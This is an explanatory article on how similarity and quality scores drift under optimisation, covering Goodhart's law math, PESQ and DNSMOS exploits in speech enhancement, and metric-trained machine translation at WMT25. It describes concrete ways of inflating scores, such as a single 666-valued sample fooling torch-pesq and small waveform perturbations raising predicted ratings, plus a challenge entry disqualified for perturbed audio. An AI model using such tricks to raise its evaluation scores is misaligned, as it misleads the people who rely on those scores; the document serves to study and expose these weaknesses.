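# How similarity scores drift from what they are meant to measure when they are optimised or used as a cutoff

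## Similarity scores, their targets and what selection does to them

A similarity score is a number on a graded scale for how close an output is to a reference, or to a set of references, that serves as the model answer. It may compare a machine translation with a human one, a recording that software has cleaned of noise with the original clean recording, a photograph of a face with a known face, or the predicted shape of a protein with the shape a designer wanted. The target is the quality developers care about, such as how good a translation is to a reader. Because the target is slow and expensive to measure, developers rely on similarity scores, which are cheap and repeatable.

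A similarity score can rank a wrong translation above a correct one. Suppose a human translator renders a foreign shop sign as "The shop is closed on Sundays", and the score is the share of a candidate's words that also occur in that reference. The candidate "The shop is open on Sundays" scores five out of six, while the correct candidate, "On Sundays the store stays shut", scores three out of six. Over thousands of ordinary sentences the score would still be informative, since bad translations usually share fewer words with the reference than good ones do. But a program that picks the candidate with the most shared words would choose the wrong translation of this sign.

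Drift means that the gap between the quality a score suggests and the target grows as optimisation or selection increases. In the mild form, called shortfall, the target still improves with further selection, but by less than the score suggests. In the severe form, called reversal, the target gets worse while the score keeps rising, so a developer would have had better outputs by stopping earlier.

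### The main kinds of score

The oldest scores for text count overlapping words. BLEU (2002) counts the runs of words that a machine translation shares with a human one, and ROUGE (2004) does much the same for summaries. To prevent inflated scores, BLEU limits the credit for repeating a matching word and penalises outputs that are too short. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of text metrics, describes the basic weakness of counting overlapping words: a paraphrase with identical meaning can get a low score.

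For sound and images, the simplest scores measure the distance between two signals. A program lines up the output with the reference, takes the difference at each sample or pixel, and adds up the differences. The total can be a very poor measure of how different the two signals seem to a person. Shifting a recording by a few thousandths of a second changes nearly every sample, but no listener would notice.

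Other scores compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for words, sentences, images or faces. Training tends to give similar items similar lists. BERTScore (2020) compares the words of an output with those of a reference by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction, so "shut" can get credit for matching "closed". These scores handle paraphrase better than word counts do, but they can still have the problem shown by the shop sign. Oliva and colleagues note that two sentences that differ only by a negation may have similar embeddings. The scores also depend on which network computes the embeddings and on the biases in its training data.

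Finally, developers can train a model on outputs that people have rated, so that it predicts the rating a new output would get, as BLEURT (2020) does for text. They can also prompt a large language model to judge outputs without this special training. In the evidence that Oliva and colleagues collect, scores from such judges agree with human ratings more than older metrics do, but the agreement is often only low to moderate and changes with the wording of the prompt. The judges also tend to favour long answers.

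### Where trust in a score comes from

Meta-evaluation tests a score by measuring how well it agrees with human judgement or another ground truth. The usual procedure is to gather outputs from several systems, have people rate them, and compute the correlation between the ratings and the scores. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings and scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The BLEU paper tested its score this way on Chinese-to-English translation, comparing whole systems rather than single sentences.

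Most of the metrics in the 2025 review were introduced with evidence that they correlated well with human ratings. But each correlation was measured on a different task, dataset and group of raters, and later tests often disagree. Rankel and colleagues (2013) found that ROUGE-1, which counts single words, was the weakest ROUGE variant on news summaries, while Peyrard and colleagues (2017) found it the strongest on different data. Scores also agree with people better on a system's average quality than on individual sentences, and the agreement tends to weaken among the best systems.

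Even a solid correlation between a score and its target is measured on a particular set of outputs, usually ordinary ones that nobody built to score well. Very few of these outputs have extreme scores, so they provide little evidence about the relation at the extreme. The relation may also change there. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so anyone who learned how measured wind speed relates to damage in normal weather will misjudge a storm. The paper also describes a subtler case, in which a simple formula fits well because the terms it omits are small over the observed range, but selecting for extreme values leads to a region where those terms are large.

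A score can also stop tracking quality when it is applied to a new kind of output, even if no one is trying to raise it. Goyal and colleagues (2022), covered in the review by Oliva and colleagues, compared news summaries by the language model GPT-3 with those of earlier systems. People preferred GPT-3's summaries, but scores based on reference summaries favoured the earlier systems, even though such scores had correlated with human ratings in the past. Past correlations are even less reliable when someone produces outputs deliberately to raise the score, because the people whose ratings established the correlation never saw outputs like these.

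### Two laws and some vocabulary

The general idea is older than machine learning. In a paper on monetary policy, published by the Reserve Bank of Australia with the proceedings of a 1975 conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means the number people aim at, not the quality it is meant to measure. Under Campbell's law, which comes from the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell's work on social programmes in the 1970s, the more decisions rely on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

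Campbell was writing about people. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in an achievement test taught the answers to test items. This is a loophole, a way to raise the score without raising the target. Optimisation by a computer can find loopholes without anyone being dishonest, as long as there is enough optimisation pressure, which is how hard someone trains, searches or selects outputs to raise the score.

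The simplest way to apply such pressure is best-of-n selection, which means producing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger n applies more pressure. A held-out score is not used in training or in selecting the outputs it is applied to, so it can serve as a check on the score used for selection.

Many systems accept, match or flag every output that reaches a cutoff score, rather than picking the single highest-scoring one. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as selection pressure too, since raising the cutoff discards more candidates. A false accept is an output that reaches the cutoff but lacks the target quality. The frequency of false accepts depends partly on the base rate, the share of candidates that have the target quality before selection.

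### Keeping the best of a hundred

How much selection costs can be worked out exactly in one simple case. Let S be the score and T the target, each measured in standard deviations from its own average, and let both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let their correlation be 0.8, which is high by the standards of the text metrics above. Then T has two parts:

T = 0.8 × S + 0.6 × Z

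Z stands for everything about the target that the score misses. It is also normal, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and is independent of S. The coefficient 0.6, which is the square root of 1 − 0.8², keeps the standard deviation of T at 1.

Suppose we produce 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score. The expected maximum of n normal draws has no simple exact formula, but the journal article *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a close approximation, (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For n = 100 this is 2.50, so the kept output's expected score is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. We selected only on S, and Z is independent of S, so the kept output's expected Z is still 0. Its expected target value is therefore 0.8 × 2.5, or about 2.0.

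The missing half a standard deviation is due to regression to the mean, in which an output that is extreme on one of two imperfectly correlated measures is, on average, less extreme on the other. This happens even without cheating or a malfunction. The top-scoring output ranks first partly because it is good and partly because errors raised its score, and those errors do not improve it on the target. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), if the score is the target plus independent normal noise, selection acts on each in proportion to its variance. At a correlation of 0.8, the target accounts for 64% of the score's variance, so 64% of any rise in the score, measured in the target's units, is real improvement and 36% is noise.

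With more candidates, the winner is better on average, but the gap between its score and its target value is wider. With 10 outputs, the winner's expected score is about 1.5 and its expected target value is 1.2. These rise to 3.2 and 2.6 with 1,000 outputs, and to 4.9 and 3.9 with a million. The ratio of target value to score stays at 0.8, while the gap grows from 0.3 to about 1 standard deviation.

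The highest-scoring output is also often not the best one available. A 2014 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Why the tails come apart*, explains this with basketball players and tennis servers. Very tall players tend to be good, but the tallest are seldom the best, because agility and coordination matter too. So few people are extremely tall that none of them is likely to be exceptional in everything else as well. Many more people are slightly shorter, and some of them will be. Similarly, far more candidate outputs score near 2 than near 3, so the group near 2 has more chances of including one with a very high Z. One reader of the essay ran simulations and found that the top item on one measure was also the top item on the other more than half the time only when the correlation exceeded about 0.95.

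### Accepting everything above a cutoff

With the same score and target, suppose a system accepts every output that scores above 2, which is about 2.3% of outputs. The calculation for this case comes from a paper on exchange rates, *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*. Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997) wanted to know why markets seem to move together differently in turbulent periods, and they derived how a correlation changes when only part of the data is kept.

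The first step is to calculate the average score of the accepted outputs. For a normal variable, this average is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the share of outputs beyond it, here 0.05399 / 0.02275, or about 2.373. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a mean target of about 1.9, another example of regression to the mean.

The cutoff reduces the variance of the scores from 1 to 1 + 2 × 2.3732 − 2.3732², or about 0.114, so the accepted scores are bunched just above 2. The variance of Z stays the same, because the cutoff does not select on Z.

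The correlation that remains follows from their first theorem:

correlation above the cutoff = 0.8 / √(0.64 + 0.36 / 0.114) ≈ 0.41

This fall in the correlation between score and target when only high scorers are considered is called range restriction. Differences in score account for 64% of the variance in the target among all outputs, but about 17% among the accepted ones, because accepted outputs have similar scores while the part of the target that the score misses varies as much as before. Stricter cutoffs lower this share further.

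| Cutoff (standard deviations) | Share accepted | Mean score | Mean target | Correlation among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 1.90 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.28 | 2.63 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 4.23 | 3.38 | 0.28 |

In this model, the formula that links T to S is the same everywhere, so the last column does not show that the score stops working at the top. Narrowing the range lowers the correlation wherever the range lies, and Boyer and colleagues show that the correlation falls more in the middle than at the ends. For two normal variables with an overall correlation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.23 within the top tenth of one of them and 0.04 within either of the tenths next to its average. Discarding the middle raises the correlation, from 0.5 to 0.77 if one keeps only the top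 and bottom 5%. A meta-evaluation that mixes very bad outputs with excellent ones can therefore make a score look better than it would on outputs of similar quality.

Real data behave similarly. The economists found a correlation of 0.504 between daily changes in the German and Japanese exchange rates against the dollar from 1991 to 1998. On days when the change in the German rate was in the top tenth, the correlation was 0.285, within the range the normal model predicts for a sample of that size. So a weak correlation among high scorers is not by itself evidence that the relation has changed. But it does make the score a rather poor guide to which accepted outputs are best.

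A mean target of 1.9 also doesn't show how many individual outputs fall short, which depends partly on the base rate of acceptable candidates. Suppose an acceptable output needs a target above 1. About 16% of all candidates meet that requirement, and with the cutoff at 2, only about 8% of accepted outputs are false accepts. If the requirement is a target above 2, the base rate drops to 2.3%, and with the same score and cutoff about 57% of accepted outputs are false accepts. A cutoff that works well for one purpose can therefore fail for another in which good candidates are rarer.

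### Why this model never gives a reversal

Each row of the table has a higher mean target than the row above it because the expected target is 0.8 times the score at every score, so it always rises with the score. Keeping only part of the range cannot turn a positive correlation between normal variables into a negative one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine what happens as selection becomes increasingly strict. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. When the measure equals the goal plus independent normal noise, they find only a very weak effect, with the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falling to zero extremely slowly.

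Independence is a strong assumption, since a score's errors may well depend on how good the output is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* but kept the goal and the error normally distributed. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still rises without limit as the cutoff rises, even though the correlation between score and goal above the cutoff vanishes. They call this case benign. The worked example meets their condition, since its error variance is about 0.56 times the variance of the goal.

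In this model, the target rises less than the score but never falls as the score rises, however large n becomes and however high the cutoff. If independent normal noise were a score's only defect, the target would therefore have to rise whenever the score did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments that optimised against models standing in for a preferred measure of quality, and in these the target sometimes fell as the score rose. Such a reversal requires something this model leaves out, such as a loophole or heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are far more common than a normal distribution allows.

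## Speech enhancement and the PESQ score

Speech enhancement removes noise, such as traffic behind a phone call, from recorded speech. Most current systems use a neural network that takes in the noisy recording and outputs an estimate of the voice alone. To train and test the network, researchers add noise to clean recordings, so every noisy recording has a clean original as its reference. The target is how good the output sounds to a listener, and developers most often use a score called PESQ in its place. Optimising for PESQ has produced both loopholes and reversals, neither of which can occur in the normal model from the previous section.

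### How PESQ works

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts a recording's mean opinion score, the average rating that a panel of listeners would give it on a scale from 1 to 5. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defined it in the standard *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), which covers telephone networks and the codecs that compress speech for them.

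The program first matches the volume of the processed and clean recordings and lines them up in time, so that a difference in volume or a short delay does not count as damage. It then estimates how loud each frequency band in each recording would seem to a listener at each moment. It combines the differences between the two sets of estimates, known as disturbances, over frequency and time and converts the result into a predicted rating.

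PESQ works fairly well on outputs that weren't designed to raise it. *Navigating PESQ* (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) compared PESQ with listeners' ratings in two tests of software that makes speech stand out from background sound, and found correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. The correlation was only 0.28 in a third listening test, which included a method optimised on PESQ.

The ITU deleted the PESQ standard in January 2024 and refers users to a successor, POLQA. In a circular proposing the deletion, the ITU explained that PESQ was meant for narrowband telephone speech and is unreliable for the time-warping, packet-loss repair and volume adjustment common in internet and mobile calls. Researchers still use PESQ heavily. A Google Scholar search by Torcoli and colleagues returned over 4,600 results for PESQ in 2024 and little more than 100 for POLQA.

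### A network trained only on PESQ

In *The PESQetarian* (2024), de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues at the University of Hamburg trained the same network design with three different loss functions. A loss function is the quantity that training is designed to minimise.

The first loss was a conventional squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the samples of the output and those of the clean recording. The second was torch-pesq, a close approximation of PESQ. The researchers used it because training requires calculating how a small change in the output would change the loss, and some steps in PESQ do not allow this calculation. Torch-pesq omits PESQ's time alignment because the network's output is already aligned with the clean recording.

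They designed the third loss to expose loopholes. It combines PESQ with SI-SDR, a measure in decibels of how much of the output's energy is clean speech rather than noise or distortion:

loss = 0.9 × PESQ loss + 0.1 × 0.5 × SI-SDR

Since training lowers the loss, it raises PESQ and lowers SI-SDR, so the network has to find outputs that score well despite heavy distortion.

The data came from VoiceBank-DEMAND, a public dataset of speech mixed with noise. Its test set has 824 recordings, with types of noise that do not occur in the training set. The table gives the average results for the first two networks. ESTOI estimates how intelligible speech is, DNSMOS is another predicted listener rating, and the word error rate is the share of words that speech recognition software gets wrong.

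| Measure | Noisy input | Trained on squared error | Trained on PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| POLQA | 3.11 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| SI-SDR (decibels) | 8.4 | 18.8 | −19.8 |
| ESTOI | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| DNSMOS | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| Word error rate | 8.3% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

The outputs' PESQ of 3.82 would have been state of the art on this dataset, but they scored worse than the untreated noisy recordings on every other measure except ESTOI. Their SI-SDR of −19.8 decibels means unwanted sound had about 95 times the energy of the speech. The recognition software still transcribed the words nearly as accurately as before, but the network had added high-pitched artefacts.

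Ten audio experts then rated five unlabelled versions of each of ten test recordings from 0 to 100: the clean original, the noisy input and the outputs of the three networks. Of the three networks, they rated the one trained on squared error highest. They rated the other two below the noisy input, with the one trained only on PESQ last. The test was small, but the POLQA and DNSMOS scores are consistent with its results.

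### One very loud sample

The network trained on the third loss put an extremely loud click at the start of each recording, which made everything after it inaudible by comparison. The researchers had to remove the click before the listening test.

De Oliveira and colleagues tested the effect of the click alone, without the network. They replaced the first sample of each noisy test recording with a fixed large number and left the rest unchanged. The best value was typically 666, in a format where samples normally lie between −1 and 1. This removed no noise, but it raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the dataset's public leaderboard in June 2024.

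The researchers found the explanation in the source code of torch-pesq. During level alignment, the program calculates each recording's loudness from the sum of its squared samples, so a single extreme value can dominate the total. Three seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second contain 48,000 samples. If their typical size is 0.05, their squares add up to 120, while a single sample of 666 adds about 444,000. The program therefore miscalculates the level of the whole recording, and so severely underestimates the disturbances in the rest of it.

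The click drops out of the calculation, although it should count as a huge disturbance. To compare frequencies, the program cuts each recording into short frames and multiplies each frame by a Hann window, a smooth curve that rises from zero and falls back to zero. The first sample of the recording falls where the curve is zero, so the 666 becomes 0. The click violates the ITU's guidance, which recommends at least half a second of silence before and after the speech.

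The researchers fixed the problem with a small change to the level alignment. They replaced the sum of the squared samples with their 85th percentile, the value that 85% of them fall below, multiplied by the number of samples. One extreme sample hardly affects a percentile, so the click had essentially no effect on the altered version. Its scores still correlated at 0.973 with real PESQ scores on the test set.

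But the network trained only on PESQ raised its score through high-pitched artefacts rather than the click, and the repair did not prevent this. The researchers also optimised six noisy recordings directly, adjusting their samples over 25,000 steps to raise the torch-pesq score. They kept the first and last few hundred samples fixed to rule out the click. Reproducing the clean recording would have given an excellent score, but the procedure raised the score in other ways. Average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and SI-SDR from 8.5 to 0.5 decibels. For some recordings, real PESQ eventually began to fall while the loss from torch-pesq, which only approximates it, was still improving.

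### PESQ as a small part of the loss

Developers usually add a PESQ term to a conventional loss rather than train on PESQ alone, which might prevent absurd outputs. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination on two existing systems.

The researchers compared versions of the first system, SB-SGMSE+, with no PESQ term, a small one and one twice as large. The second, SEMamba, normally trains alongside a network that learns to predict PESQ, and part of its loss depends on that prediction. The researchers compared it with a version without that part of the loss. They tested all versions on VoiceBank-DEMAND, which had supplied the training data, and on EARS-WHAM, a harder dataset that was new to the systems.

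In SB-SGMSE+, the two PESQ terms raised PESQ on the familiar data from 2.91 to 3.56 and 3.73, but SI-SDR fell from 19.4 decibels to 13.2 and 7.7 respectively. In SEMamba, PESQ rose only from 3.35 to 3.42 on the familiar data and fell from 2.21 to 2.16 on the new data. The researchers suggest that the second network had learned to predict PESQ from too narrow a set of recordings, so it predicted poorly on other recordings.

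Twelve audio experts then listened to pairs of outputs without knowing which version was which, and chose the better one. The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices among the three SB-SGMSE+ versions into strengths that add up to 1. The version without PESQ had a strength of 0.534, the one with the small PESQ term 0.371 and the one with the large term 0.095. Under this model, listeners would prefer the version without PESQ to the small-term version about 59% of the time, and to the large-term version about 85% of the time. The experts also preferred SEMamba without its PESQ part, by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.03).

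The damage depended on the weight of the PESQ term. On familiar data, the small term made little difference to listeners, even though it raised PESQ scores greatly. Listeners' preference for the versions without PESQ was clearer on the new data.

Many papers would not show this, because they report PESQ alongside three composite measures, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, which are weighted sums of PESQ and other scores. de Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounts for 59%, 69% and 91% of the variance in these measures, respectively. A system that exploits PESQ will therefore tend to improve on all four, which readers may mistake for independent confirmation.

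### Predicted ratings without a reference

Real recordings usually have no clean original to compare with, so developers use neural networks that predict listeners' ratings from the output alone. DNSMOS is one of the most common. These predictors are not strictly similarity scores, but developers use them for the same purpose as PESQ, and they also drift.

In 2026 this affected the REAL-TSE Challenge, a competition to extract one chosen speaker's voice from recordings of real conversations. The organisers ranked entries on four measures: errors in the transcribed words, similarity to the speaker's voice, predicted sound quality, and whether speech appears only when the chosen person is talking. They originally planned to measure sound quality with OVRL, the overall rating from DNSMOS.

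Klement, Masuyama and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories won one of the two tracks. In *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (2026), they describe several leaderboard entries with DNSMOS scores above 3.5, although clean speech from a standard dataset scores only about 3.2. To show how such scores could arise, they adjusted each waveform in their own system's output on the development data over 200 steps to raise DNSMOS, allowing only very small changes. The average DNSMOS score rose from 2.83 to 4.18. Transcription errors, voice similarity, speech timing and P808 (a different version of DNSMOS) stayed the same to two decimal places.

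This demonstration was separate from the winning entry. The team held no formal listening test, but they describe the added sound as barely perceptible, so it probably did not improve the speech much. The winning entry had made modest use of DNSMOS and voice similarity in training. When Klement and colleagues retrained the system without these two measures, the voice similarity score dropped from 0.55 to 0.47, but they heard no significant difference in the speaker's identity.

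The organisers reached a similar view of DNSMOS. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge*, compared scores with human ratings for the top five entries. On the track that the Mitsubishi team won, the correlation was about 0.18 for OVRL and 0.47 for P808. Range restriction lowers correlations among top entries, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because both scores were computed on the same recordings. The organisers replaced OVRL with P808 in the official ranking. They also disqualified one submission whose audio had been perturbed to inflate its scores.

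### Raising four predicted ratings at once

An obvious defence is to use several predictors, in the hope that a trick that fools one will not fool the others. Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, tested this on seven systems from another competition, the URGENT 2026 speech enhancement challenge. They left the systems alone and modified their outputs, using gradient descent to minimise

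(1 − λ) × distance from the original output − λ × average predicted rating

The average covers four predictors: DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ. The weight λ sets the optimisation pressure, and the researchers used 0.005 and 0.05.

All four ratings rose for all seven systems. At the higher weight, DNSMOS rose by 0.50 to 0.75 points and NISQA by 1.67 to 2.06. Distill-MOS, a fifth predictor held out as a check, changed by no more than 0.03 in either direction, and PESQ fell slightly.

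Eleven listeners rated original and modified outputs from two of the systems on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating changed by −0.2, −1.2 and −0.7 points in the three comparisons, and none of these changes was statistically significant. With so few listeners, the test could have missed a real effect, so Ochiai and colleagues also calculated the largest changes consistent with the data. These were 1.8, 4.3 and 2.2 points in either direction, while the two original systems differed by 8.5 points in the same test. The optimisation therefore had little or no effect on listeners' ratings.

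It could still have changed the competition, because only the top six systems went on to the challenge's own listening test. The organisers' baseline system stood 13th on the leaderboard that the researchers studied, and modifying its outputs at the higher weight moved it up to 6th. Optimising DNSMOS alone did not help, because the other predicted ratings mostly fell, and the baseline stayed at 13th or dropped to 15th. Using several predictors therefore defeated an attack on one of them but not an attack on all four. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) applied the same test to different predictors and found that they also differ greatly in how easily they can be exploited.

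### Combined rewards

Several groups have used these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The system produces several outputs for the same noisy recording, a program scores each one, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In *FlowSE-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) first used DNSMOS as the only reward. It rose from about 3.36 to 3.59 within 1,500 training steps, an increase they considered implausible. They then combined DNSMOS with voice similarity and a score for whether the output has the same content as the clean recording. DNSMOS reached 3.55, and the other two scores also improved. But all three were part of the reward, and there was no listening test, so the result does not establish that the speech sounded better.

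Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, did run one. Their combined reward was

DNSMOS + (1 − word error rate) + UTMOS

They trained a system called UniSE with this reward and with each of its three parts alone, and asked 21 people to compare the outputs in pairs. From the choices they calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

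| Reward | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Combined | 1571 |
| Word error rate only | 1541 |
| UTMOS only | 1494 |
| None (original system) | 1476 |
| DNSMOS only | 1335 |

The system trained on the combined reward leads the original by 95 points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons. In another reversal, training on DNSMOS alone made the system worse than no further training. The combined reward's 30-point lead over word error rate alone is weak evidence that all three parts are needed, because each person judged only ten samples and Berdoz and colleagues give no margins of error.

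Combined scores may have worked better here than in the URGENT experiment because of how they were used. Ochiai and colleagues could alter every sample of each waveform, and they used the predictors' gradients to find the most effective changes. Reinforcement learning on UniSE used only the final scores and penalised moving too far from the original system. Its reward also included word error rate, which rises if the speech becomes unintelligible. Neither group tested which of these differences matters.

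A similar experiment in text-to-speech, where a system reads out written text and there is no noise to remove, gave a more modest result. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, trained one system with various single rewards and with an equal-weight combination of word error rate, Distill-MOS and UTMOSv2, a newer relative of UTMOS. Thirty listeners made 300 comparisons. Training on SCOREQ alone brought that score close to its best possible value but ruined the speech, and the system's Elo rating fell from 2098 to 1675. The combined reward avoided this collapse, with a rating of 2125, and Distill-MOS alone did about as well, at 2115. The margins of error were around 100 points, so listeners did not clearly prefer either version to the original system.

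## Machine translation ranked by metrics and by human judges

The speech experiments compared scores with the opinions of 10 to 30 listeners. Machine translation offers evidence on a larger scale, because the organisers of WMT, an annual conference and competition, rank many systems both with automatic metrics and with human judges. In 2025, a system trained to score well on such metrics came first in the automatic ranking for nearly every language pair, but human judges usually ranked other systems above it.

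### How learned metrics score a translation

Researchers train most of these metrics on translations that people have rated. COMET takes the source sentence, the candidate translation and a human reference. A multilingual language model computes an embedding for each, and a smaller network turns the embeddings into a predicted rating. CometKiwi also predicts a rating but doesn't use a reference, much as DNSMOS rates speech without a clean original.

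XCOMET also marks the words it predicts to be wrong and grades each error as minor, major or critical. Its overall score, like CometKiwi's, runs from 0 to 1. MetricX predicts the size of the error on a scale from 0 to 25, so lower is better. Some versions of it work with or without a reference. The suffixes XL and XXL mark larger versions of a metric. GEMBA-ESA prompts a general language model, without special training, to rate a translation from 0 to 100.

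### Three ways to raise a metric

Reranking is best-of-n selection applied to translation, with a metric that needs no reference as the score.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a system's candidate translations as references for one another. It compares each candidate with all the others and picks the one with the highest average similarity, on the assumption that a translation close to most of the others is unlikely to be badly wrong. The similarity score could be, for example, the share of words that two candidates have in common.

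| Candidate | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The train leaves at five" | 0.8 (B), 0.6 (C) | 0.7 |
| B: "The train leaves at nine" | 0.8 (A), 0.8 (C) | 0.8 |
| C: "The train departs at nine" | 0.6 (A), 0.8 (B) | 0.7 |

The program picks B, which shares "leaves" with A and "nine" with C. This is a good choice if the train leaves at nine. But the program would also pick B if the time in the source sentence were five, because word overlap between candidates does not depend on the source. Developers usually replace word overlap with a learned metric such as COMET, which takes the source into account.

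Reinforcement learning changes the system itself, as in the speech experiments. GRPO, a common version, favours translations that score above the average for a group of translations of the same text. Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding can only choose among translations the system already produces, but reinforcement learning can gradually lead it to produce translations it almost never produced before.

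### What happens when COMET makes the choice

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022), Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich used the second method to search for errors that COMET penalises too little. Such errors can be hard to find in an ordinary meta-evaluation if translation systems seldom make them. But when COMET is used to choose among many sampled translations, errors that barely lower its score can appear in the chosen outputs.

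Amrhein and Sennrich found, in experiments with English and German, that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. In the train example, a metric that scored "five" and "nine" almost as synonyms would give the three candidates about the same similarity scores, so the departure time would have little influence on the choice. Training COMET on additional synthetic data did not fully remove the problem.

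*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Geza Kovacs, Daniel Deutsch and Markus Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings of translations selected in this way. As expected, the metric used for selection overestimated their quality. Other neural metrics did too, although they had played no part in the selection. A second neural metric is therefore a weaker check than a held-out score should be, perhaps because the metrics are trained on similar human ratings and share some errors.

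Kovacs and his colleagues then selected translations using several metrics together. Human judges rated these translations higher than those selected with a single metric. Ochiai and colleagues did not get a similar improvement from combining four speech predictors, perhaps because they altered the recordings directly instead of choosing among finished outputs.

### The 2025 competition

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Research teams and companies submitted 36, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services. Optimising against metrics was common. Eleven teams, for example, reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding.

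People judged translations in 16 language pairs. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then rated it from 0 to 100. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators classified the errors instead. The score for these two pairs is a sum of penalties, and the best possible score is 0.

The automatic ranking combined XCOMET-XL, MetricX, CometKiwi-XL and two versions of GEMBA-ESA, one run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the other on Cohere's Command A. To put the five on a common scale, the organisers calculated for each metric

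(system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

They averaged the five results and rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had shown that learned metrics work, they used only chrF++, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human reference in short runs of characters and words.

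Shy-hunyuan-MT, a version of Tencent's Hunyuan model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it with GRPO, using rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA run on the language model DeepSeek V3. Three of the five metrics in the organisers' ranking were closely related to these scores, though not identical to them.

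Excluding the human translations that the organisers included for comparison, human judges put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The table shows the human ranks of Shy-hunyuan-MT in seven pairs where its automatic rank was 1.0. These ranks count human translation as an entry, and are given as ranges where neighbouring entries did not differ statistically significantly.

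| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score | Its human rank | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 5–6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 | Algharb, 88.4 |
| Korean (penalties) | −2.5 | 1–3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −2.7 |

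The gap between the two rankings varies widely by language. In Chinese, Shy-hunyuan-MT was 0.2 points behind the leader and 4.4 ahead of Gemini. In Korean, Shy-hunyuan-MT, Gemini and the human translation did not differ significantly. In Japanese, Shy-hunyuan-MT was about 6 points behind Gemini, and In2x, second in the automatic ranking, ranked somewhere between 9th and 16th with human judges.

Kocmi and colleagues write that the discrepancy "may be due to" the metrics in Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward. They saw similar falls for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking. But the competition did not include a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without those metrics, so its results cannot show how the training affected the translations. The system was still the best in the constrained track, for openly released models of up to 20 billion parameters, and was in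 the winning group there for 10 language pairs, so in most languages a shortfall is more likely than a reversal.

The organisers' earlier report, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), shows the same pattern in the scores for individual metrics. For English to Czech, Shy-hunyuan-MT was well ahead of Gemini on XCOMET, by 0.639 to 0.574, and also led on MetricX and CometKiwi. Gemini was slightly ahead on both versions of GEMBA, and human judges also rated it higher, by 88.7 to 87.1.

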